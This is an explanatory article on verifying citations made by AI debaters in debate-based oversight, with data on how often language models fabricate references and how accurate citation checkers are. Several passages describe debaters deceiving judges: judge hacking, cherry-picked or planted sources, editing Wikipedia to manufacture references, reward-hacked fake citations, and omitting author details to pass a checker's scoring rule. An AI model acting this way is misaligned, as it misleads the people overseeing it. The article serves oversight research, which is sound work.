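# Checking the citations of AI debaters: does the source exist, does it support the claim, and who pays for the check?

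## What has to be checked when an AI debater cites a source?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either debater reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to evaluate directly.

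In the debate game, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Later experiments usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other.

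The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with arguments and with a theorem about idealised judges, but they say that whether it holds is an empirical question, and that the answer could differ between settings. In their example debate about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument down to a statement simple enough to settle, rather than survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

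Experimenters find out what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the consultant the correct answer half of the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards higher ratings. If the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, that method can produce a model that merely sounds truthful. Debate adds a second expert with a reason to point out when the first only sounds truthful. The judge is still fallible, though, and debaters can learn to exploit the judge's biases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the current term for this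 danger, "judge hacking", in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Why a citation is an awkward move

Unlike the rest of the exchange, the judge can't check Bob's last statement about the passport office by reasoning about the transcript. The judge has to know already whether expedited service takes two weeks, look it up, or take Bob's word for it. A link to a government page would give the judge a better reason to believe Bob, but only if the page exists and gives that figure.

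Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden, so their rules let a debater show the judge a small piece of something too large to read in full, such as part of a webpage, as long as the debater cannot falsify that piece. In their image experiment, a debater chose which pixel to reveal, and the program prevented the debater from misreporting it. There is no such safeguard when a debater describes a paper's findings, and the judge sees only that description because the paper is not in the transcript.

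Formal models of debate tend to leave out this difficulty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a model in which search results come from an oracle, a black box that the verifier can query directly when the debaters disagree. A judge who reads a citation without opening the source has not made that query.

The debaters' incentives make it important to check their citations. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, Bowman (2023) described a set-up where the judge's final confidence determines the reward. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Bowman thinks the debaters won't simply make things up because they have to back factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can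 run. But if the judge never opens the link, a debater gets the same reward for citing a paper that only looks decisive as for citing one that is. When a listener asked what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong, Bowman replied that the judge has to verify that the evidence really comes from its stated sources, and conceded that this makes reliable debates very expensive.

The same incentive had already appeared outside debate. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web and collecting references. They wanted references because it is much easier to assess how well a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But they warned that their training procedure encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references represented the evidence fairly,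 and that citations made the answers look more authoritative. They suggested debate as one remedy, with models trained to find evidence on both sides.

Nakano and colleagues would use debate to check references, and Bowman would use references to check debaters. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they are circular unless somebody eventually opens the source.

### The parts of a citation

Suppose two models debate whether a city should keep its low-emission zone, an area that charges the most polluting vehicles to enter. The debater in favour writes that a cohort study, which followed local children over time, found that the zone cut childhood asthma admissions by 30%. The debater names the study's authors, journal and year, and quotes the words "a 30% reduction over two years". The study is real, but its 30% reduction was in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic, and the researchers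 saw no clear change in admissions.

This citation has four parts:

- The **claim** is the statement that the debater wants the judge to accept, here that admissions fell by 30% because of the zone.
- The **reference** is the description that should lead a reader to a work: authors, title, journal, year, perhaps a web address.
- The **source** is the work itself.
- The **passage** is the place in the source that is supposed to bear on the claim.

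The transcript contains the claim, the reference and sometimes a copy of the passage, but never the whole source. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same structure for the output of their model GopherCite, which had to write a claim, a document title and a quotation in a fixed format that a program could parse.

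Each check covers one claim–citation pair, meaning a statement and the source cited for it. A sentence with two references gives two pairs, and a paper that supports one statement may be useless as a source for the next.

Isolating the claim takes some care, especially in a debate, where speakers keep referring back to earlier turns. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) treats this problem carefully. Before checking "He was 25 years old", a checker (the program, model or person carrying out a test) has to rewrite it as a sentence that makes sense alone, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If a debater follows the asthma sentence with "and the same study showed it worked in poorer districts too", the checker has to settle what "it" is and what "worked" means before looking anything up. A debater who stays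 vague makes the claim harder to check and possibly harder to refute.

### Existence, quotation and support

An **existence check** tests whether the cited work can be found and matches the details given. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) split a reference into fields (title, authors, venue, year, identifiers and minor details such as page numbers) and compare each field with the records they find. A reference is fabricated if the work does not exist, or if the reference mixes real and invented details so that it identifies no real work. A wrong year on an otherwise correct entry is an error but not a fabrication, since a reader can still tell which paper the debater meant.

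Definitions of a fake citation differ. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes fabricated references as plausible-looking entries that match no real publication, but its formal rule counts a citation as fake if any one of five fields conflicts with the record. The rule allows some tolerance for variant names and for preprints published later. Two checkers using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a reference and still disagree on whether to call it fake.

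A **quotation check** tests whether the quoted words appear in the source. If the source text is available, this is mostly string matching. The check applies only to direct quotations, so it can't test the citations of a debater who always paraphrases.

A **support check** tests whether the source, read in context, bears out the claim attached to it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* frames the test as whether an ordinary reader who has seen the source would agree to the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in. Such a reader would not agree to that sentence for the asthma claim. Menick and colleagues describe a division of labour in which a program can establish that a quotation is verbatim, while people judge whether it supports the answer.

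The table runs the invented citation through all three tests, first as described and then supposing that the debater had made the study up.

| Test | The study is real | The study is made up |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes: authors, title, journal and year match a record | Fails, provided the search was wide enough to mean something |
| Quotation | Passes: "a 30% reduction over two years" is in the results section | Cannot run, for want of a text to search |
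| Support | Fails: the 30% is nitrogen dioxide, and admissions showed no clear change | Cannot run, and the claim about admissions stays open |

The middle column is the awkward case for a judge because the citation passes two of the three checks, and each pass makes the claim look better. A judge who stops after the quotation check could easily end up more confident in a false statement than a judge who checked nothing. Checking the topic wouldn't help either. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores citations on whether the link works, whether the page is on the same subject as the claim, and whether the page supports the specific facts, and it places these in rising order of difficulty. The asthma citation would pass on subject, because the study is about that zone in that city.

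*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written investment research, describes a report which said that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited a real government page about that investigation, but the page's timetable gave the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, but the page it cited had never existed, as far as a web archive could show. A bad citation is evidence about the debater's care or honesty, and it removes one reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't make the opposite answer right.

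A citation can also fail one test and still pass a later one. Suppose the other debater reports the fall in nitrogen dioxide correctly but puts a loose paraphrase inside quotation marks. That citation fails the quotation check and passes the support check. Both checks do require the source to exist, since nobody can compare a claim with a text that isn't there. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that tools that work by reading the source's content "fail silently" when the web address is fabricated. A judge therefore needs to be able to tell whether a claim was found to be unsupported or was never checked.

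Sources also support claims to different degrees. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) classes a citation as a major error if the source fails to substantiate the claim, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. One example is an article on the treatment of oesophageal cancer, cited for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of the disease. Minor errors are oversimplifications and trivial slips, such as citing a paper that found no link between serum retinol (vitamin A in the blood) and breast cancer as evidence of no link with cancer in general. The asthma citation is clearly a major error, though it is debatable whether the study contradicts the claim or merely fails to substantiate it.

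Mogull opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". The existence check covers imaginary sources, the quotation check covers misquotation and the support check covers inapplicable sources, but none of them covers unreliable ones. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. A debater can also mislead with a sound source, by citing the one study that found an effect and leaving out several that failed to replicate it. Checking a single claim–citation pair won't reveal this selection, but Menick and colleagues suggest that an opponent with its own quotations could expose it.

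### Closed texts and the open web

The difficulty of the tests depends on where the sources come from. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the only source is a science-fiction story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. A debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are verbatim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, use a similar arrangement, with a tool that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. With a closed text like this, nobody has to check whether the source exists, and a string search is enough to check the quotations. The judge still has to decide whether the quoted words support the claim, without seeing the sentences around them.

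*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to ordinary research. Its debaters debate factual claims about COVID-19 and cite real reference sources, but the experimenters supplied those sources and so know which ones the debaters have.

On the open web, a debater may cite any page, paper, court filing or dataset, and the checker has no complete list to search. Finding the source confirms that it exists, but a search can miss a real source because of a paywall, a server timeout, a page that has moved or been deleted, or a database that never covered that kind of document. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, includes the log of an agent running on GPT-5 that looked for a court opinion in CourtListener, a database of American case law, and found nothing. A wider web search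 found a federal court filing that quoted the citation, but Google Scholar returned nothing. The agent correctly concluded that absence from both databases did not prove the opinion was invented. Each further search takes time and model calls, and the rules of the debate determine which participant has to supply them.

A debater might also be able to edit the web pages it cites. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model able to fill in online forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They thought the risk from WebGPT was very low because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. A debater with an ordinary browser would not have these limits, and a page it had planted could pass all three tests.

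## How often do language models cite works that do not exist?

Language models still invent references, at rates that vary widely with the model, the subject and the wording of the request. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage. The share of answers naming a paper that the researchers could not find ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Most published rates also describe models without web search, so they may not apply to AI debaters, which may have a browser and have a reason to make their case look well sourced.

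### Why models invent references

References follow a fixed format of surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary, and a journal. Models learn this format thoroughly because it appears millions of times in their training data, but the details that identify one paper may appear together only a handful of times. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference that matches no paper it has memorized.

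Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of such errors. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the distribution of text in a large corpus. Some facts, like spellings, follow patterns that the model can learn. Others are arbitrary: knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with high probability

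error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies. The small terms shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The bound uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the training text.

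This account fits references less well than birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that a published paper usually appears in several places, such as other papers' bibliographies, indexes and its authors' CVs. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the statistical argument doesn't imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store much more than titles. The evidence on well-known papers fits that suggestion. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on computer science papers rose with the number of times a paper had been cited, and that the model reproduced references almost verbatim above roughly 1,000 citations, far more than most papers receive.

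Models also recall some parts of a reference better than others, which helps to explain why mixed references are so common. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on the title and the first author rose with a paper's citation count (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50), while accuracy on the year was almost unrelated to it (0.04). A prominent researcher's name appears alongside a topic in far more documents than any one of their titles does. So a model asked about low-emission zones may name someone who studies them and then invent a title that this person could have written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found signs of this in published papers. Where the authors given for a non-existent title matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. Topaz and colleagues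 also found that the author list was wrong in 48.3% of references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, typically because the model had kept the right first author and invented the coauthors.

Later stages of training could teach a model to answer that it has no reference. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. In a debate where nobody opens the sources, a made-up reference carries no penalty, like a wrong guess on most benchmarks.

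### Rates for models working from memory

The early figures that later studies quote most often come from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Naser (2026) recounts that study in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* and also audits ten deployed models, looking up 69,557 references in the scholarly databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

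Naser's headline rates run from 11.4% to 56.8%. They count a reference as hallucinated if it scores below 80 out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year match a database record. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 to be genuine. More than half of the "hallucinated" references fall in that band, so most of those are probably real works with faulty details. Counting only scores below 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and changes the ranking.

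| Model | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The rates in both columns may be too low, though, for a model citing freely from memory. By the stricter count, 55.0% of references were hallucinated when Naser asked for "seminal" works and 74.1% when Naser asked for recent ones. Both rates are higher than the overall 41.7%, most likely because the overall figure includes prompts in which the model picked five papers from a list and so had little opportunity to invent any.

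The rates by field probably have the same flaw, but their order makes sense. Naser found the lowest rate in natural language processing and AI (26.6%), followed by biomedicine (39.4%), climate and environmental science (41.8%) and structural engineering (50.1%). Naser attributes this order to how much of each field's literature is in the training data. An earlier experiment by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser cites, found a similar pattern within psychiatry, with GPT-4o fabricating 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

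Naser also ran an "unprompted" control, but its prompts, printed in the appendix, tell the model not to cite specific papers. The 3,030 responses contained no formal citations, and Naser concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. The result shows that models follow the instruction not to cite, but it doesn't show how often they would cite real or invented works if the prompt neither requested nor forbade citations.

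Newer models do better, but how much better depends heavily on the task. Topaz and colleagues' test included five models released in 2026. Among these models' responses, 35.3% named a paper that the researchers could not find, and 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic field. The test was hard because 50 of its 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

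In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) set an easier task. They asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 published papers, again without searching. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a database record and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At high effort, these shares were 84.8% and 6.8%. The remaining references were possible matches. Some of the unmatched works may be real, so the model probably invented fewer than a tenth of its references at high effort.

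A debater's task is closer to the harder test, because a debater needs a source for one particular claim, whereas a model free to suggest any 20 relevant papers can keep to famous ones. But the newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026, and current models may well do better.

### What web search changes

A model that searches the web can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how well this works with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. Because every paper existed, the test measures how often a searching model gets the details of a real paper wrong, not how often it invents one.

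Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% belonged to another work or to the wrong version. Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. Most of the faulty entries had one or two bad fields, and the model largely replaced the paper's details with those of another paper in only 14 of 1,372. A reader could still find the right paper despite nearly all of these errors, but a strict checker might call some of the entries fake.

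The models got only 65.0% of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 92.7% for highly cited older papers, even though they searched for more than 97% of the recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when search is available, though they could not tell which fields a model had copied and which it had reconstructed.

Their experiment had no condition with search turned off, and Naser, Topaz and Mobini tested no model with it turned on. We can therefore only infer that search makes invented works rarer, based on how search works and on comparisons between rather different studies. The inference is reasonable, but a model with a browser can still cite a real page for something the page does not contain. Zhao and colleagues think this misuse of real sources is already more common than invention, and harder to detect.

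### Invented references in published papers

Rates of fabricated citations measured in the laboratory don't account for the models' users, who may catch the mistakes. Zhao and colleagues looked for uncaught mistakes in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), which host papers that may not have been peer reviewed, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

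They first searched for each cited title in a database built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some real works fail even this procedure, because the databases don't cover them or the software garbles the title. That failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025. They consider this a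 lower bound, because their matching is lenient and tests only the title.

The failure rate rose more after 2022 in fields where the writing shows more signs of AI assistance (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields), and the same relation holds across individual papers. This suggests that language models contributed to the increase, though other causes are possible. Most of the increase comes from papers in which a few references fail to match, and only a little from papers in which most of them do.

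An excess over a baseline can estimate how many references are fabricated, but it can't identify which ones. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 references failed to match before 2023 and that 140 fail now. The excess is 40, so a reference drawn at random from the 140 has a 40/140 chance, or about 29%, of belonging to it. A judge who called all 140 fabricated would be wrong about 100 of them. Zhao and colleagues reason the same way when they study who cites and who gets cited. They give each unmatched reference a probability of being a model's invention and assign the remaining probability to an ordinary failure to match.

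Judging a single reference takes more work. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, researchers searched Semantic Scholar for the titles of 904 suspicious references. A second reviewer then searched bibliographic databases, publishers' pages and the web for any that still lacked a credible record. The researchers classed a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches failed to find it and some of its details were verifiably fabricated.

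Counts based on judging each reference individually can be far lower. An earlier audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues for *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap is probably because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and so would have missed invented references that had neither.

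Editorial checks miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues used 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected to estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions pass moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Publication in a journal is therefore weak evidence that a paper's references are real. Some of the non-existent works now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so even a debater that searches honestly could cite one.

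### Why a debater may differ from an ordinary user

The wording of a request can greatly change how often language models fabricate references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve versions of open models 900 questions on US case law, medicine and other sciences. Some versions had only been pretrained, and others had further training. Among those with further training, 34% of answers to the plain question contained at least one fabricated reference. The share was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, and 74% when it asked for at least two citations, so length explains only part of the rise to 74%.

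Naboulsi asked whether this is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. A simple evaluator that scored only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, rated the final trained model's answer above the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because it contained more citations. But most of the rise in fabrication appeared after the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than after the later stages, which reward it for preferred or correct answers. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be a cause but that the study doesn't prove it, since a model simply following the request could produce the same figures. The study tested no frontier models.

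A debater is under both kinds of pressure, because the format calls for evidence and training rewards persuading a judge who may be no more careful than Naboulsi's evaluator. A debater assigned the wrong answer may also need a source that does not exist. It can't decline half the time, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, without weakening its case. An opponent who looks up references would lower the rate again, perhaps by a lot, but none of these studies trained or tested a debater.

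## How does a program check that a cited source exists?

A program checks a reference by looking for an independent record of the work and comparing it with the reference. A good match settles most cases within seconds. A reference with no match is harder to judge, because the work may be invented or just missing from the indexes searched. In a test on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, the most precise checker caught 81% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound ones. A flag is a good reason for a judge to look closer, but it shouldn't decide a debate, because most flags will be false if fabricated references are rare.

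### From a line of text to a record

Checkers follow much the same sequence of steps. CiteTracer, the system that Li and colleagues built, first parses the reference, splitting it into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers. A parsing error makes every later comparison unreliable. CiteTracer labeled 34 of 1,023 correct references as hallucinated when they came in a structured format, and 69 of 1,015 when it had to extract them from a PDF page. A debate transcript has no page layout to cause such errors, but a debater may mention only "the big Swedish study", which gives the parser almost no information. A judge can prevent this by requiring a fixed format for references.

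Many checkers use a language model to parse references, and its output can vary. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detector* that their checker may split the same reference differently on two runs, which can change the verdict.

Next, the checker follows any identifier in the reference, such as a DOI or an arXiv number. This is quick because an identifier should lead to exactly one paper, but the checker still has to compare that paper's title with the cited one. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) studied 423 faulty references from real manuscripts. Of the references they couldn't trace to a single source, 39 had an arXiv number. Of these numbers, 35 were valid, but all 35 led to a paper with a different title.

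A checker that tests only whether the DOI works caught 21.8% of the faulty references in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for reference checkers (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). To guard against misleading identifiers, *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to re-examine a reference if its link leads to a paper with a dissimilar title. Without this step, accuracy on physics references fell from 88.9% to 84.9%.

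If the identifiers don't show whether the source exists, the checker searches by title and author. CiteTracer works through its sources from cheap to expensive. It starts with a stored copy of DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and with references it has already verified. It then tries any links in the reference, eight scholarly databases at once, and finally the open web. It stops as soon as the evidence shows the reference is real, so only doubtful references go through the whole search. Tong and colleagues' system, CiteAnchor, follows a similar order, and 87% of the references in its main test needed no paid web search.

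### Comparing the fields

For each field, CiteAnchor records whether the reference agrees with the record, contradicts it, or can't be compared because information is missing. It compares titles by the words they share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two titles, then

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

containment = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

One reference in the test had the subtitle "Challenges and opportunities", which the Crossref record lacked. The overlap was 0.80, which looks doubtful, but the containment was 1.00 because every word of the shorter title appeared in the longer one. The authors and the year matched. CiteAnchor passed the case to a language model, which correctly treated the two as the same work.

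Titles are poor evidence on their own, because models invent plausible ones. Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It marked 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly matching, and it passed the other 6 as verified. Among the partly matching references, titles averaged 93.6 out of 100 for similarity to a real title, but author lists averaged 8.1, so almost all of the evidence against these references came from the author lists.

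A debater could also exploit their scoring rule. The title counts for 60% of the score, the authors for 25% and the venue for 15%, and a reference needs 80 points to pass as verified. If the authors or the venue are missing, the program uses the title's score in their place. An invented title might score 85 for similarity to a real one. If the reference also lists invented authors and a venue that match nothing, it gets 51 points, and the program labels it likely hallucinated. If it leaves out both the authors and the venue, it gets 85 points and passes. A debater trained against this checker could learn to leave details out, so a judge should treat a missing author list as a reason for doubt.

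A conflict between author lists isn't conclusive either, because many database records are incomplete. CiteAnchor counts extra names in a reference as an error only if two independent records lack them.

### "Not found" and "does not exist"

After comparing the fields, the checker returns a verdict. Li and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into twelve codes under three verdicts.

| Verdict | Codes |
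|---|---|
| Real | R1: exact match. R2: harmless formatting differences, such as an abbreviated venue. R3: author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1: a nickname or another spelling of an author's name. P2: a non-academic source, such as a blog post. P3: minor details, such as page numbers, that no record confirms or contradicts |
| Hallucinated | H1: wrong title. H2: wrong authors. H3: wrong venue. H4: wrong year. H5: wrong identifier. H6: minor details that a record contradicts |

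"Hallucinated" is a harsh word for some of these, since H6 includes real papers cited with the wrong page numbers. The added category "potential" is useful because it flags a reference for a person to check without accusing anybody. General-purpose models seldom use such a category, even when they have it. Li and colleagues gave 271 references that belonged in it to GPT-5.5, which called 174 of them hallucinated. CiteTracer classified all 271 correctly, although its designers had built both the categories and the test.

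A checker needs a middle verdict mostly because the databases have gaps. Kim and colleagues looked up every reference in one part of their benchmark in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. When they flagged any reference whose title was missing from at least one of the three, they flagged 72.9% of the sound references. Flagging only those missing from all three cut this to 4.9%, with the same searches and matching program. The databases cover different literatures, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them.

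The stricter rule also caught far fewer faulty references, 25.1% instead of 83.5%, because many of them have a real paper's title but errors in other details. A checker therefore has to look for details that contradict the record, as well as for papers missing from the indexes.

Language models with search tools tend to make the same mistake as the rule that flags any gap. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of sound references when it worked from memory and 43.1% when it could look them up. They attribute the increase to how the model combined the results, since it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

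A search can also return nothing because it never ran. During the study, Semantic Scholar rejected every request made with the researchers' access key. A program that reads such a rejection as "no record" treats a technical fault as evidence that the source doesn't exist. The checker that Neralla and colleagues tested has this problem, because it gives a reference a score of zero when an overloaded database sends an empty reply.

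Kim and colleagues also measured how a checker performs when it has to classify every reference as sound or faulty. Their own program, bibtex-updater, left 14% of references unresolved. When they counted these as sound, the program caught 82.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the sound ones. When they counted them as faulty, it caught 98.7% and wrongly flagged 14.0%. Forcing an answer therefore either misses many faulty references or nearly triples the number of sound ones wrongly flagged. These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy, since the researchers developed it alongside the benchmark.

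CiteTracer and CiteAnchor don't separate references that can't be found from fake ones clearly enough for a debate. When CiteTracer finds no evidence for an academic reference, it sends the reference to the part of the system that judges hallucinations. CiteAnchor calls a reference fake if none of its search routes finds a matching work, and 220 of the 432 flags in its main test were of this kind. In a debate, the better verdict in such cases is "unresolved", unless the indexes would almost certainly contain the source, such as a recent article in a major journal. The judge can then give the citation no weight without treating the debater as dishonest.

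### Which work did the debater mean?

A reference can contain errors and still lead to a real source. One reference in Tong and colleagues' collection gives the title of a real paper, ATOM3D, but seven of the ten authors it lists are not among the paper's 13 authors. A judge needs to know both that the author list is wrong and that the paper exists, because it is then possible to check whether the paper supports the claim.

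CiteAnchor first decides whether a reference is faulty, then separately decides whether its remaining details identify one real work. If several works fit, or none does, it suggests no source. Of the 423 faulty references, 252 led to an identifiable work, and in 185 of these only the authors were wrong. Tong and colleagues couldn't trace the other 171 to a single work. That doesn't prove they were fabricated, because some of them could fit several real works.

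Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAnchor got both decisions right for 74.7% of the references, compared with 58.4% for the same model with ordinary web search. Web search was better at suggesting sources for the references that led to one, but it flagged only 31.0% of the 171 that didn't without suggesting a source, compared with 92.4% for CiteAnchor. For the rest of the 171, web search either accepted the reference or suggested a real work in its place. Such a suggestion could help a debater who had invented a reference, by making the invention look like a mistake in citing a real paper.

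### How accurate are the checkers?

Recall is the share of faulty references that a checker catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Tong and colleagues report both for the 3,356 references that Shi and colleagues collected from real manuscripts, of which 467 are faulty and 2,889 sound. GPTZero is a commercial tool, and CiteAudit is Shi and colleagues' own checker. The last column shows precision recalculated as if only 1% of references were faulty.

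| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Recall | Precision | Precision at 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 | 0.724 | 0.199 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 | 0.784 | 0.210 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 | 0.747 | 0.316 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 | 0.752 | 0.460 | 0.05 |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 | 0.951 | 0.749 | 0.16 |
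| GPT-5.6 Luna from memory | 120 | 54 | 0.257 | 0.690 | 0.12 |
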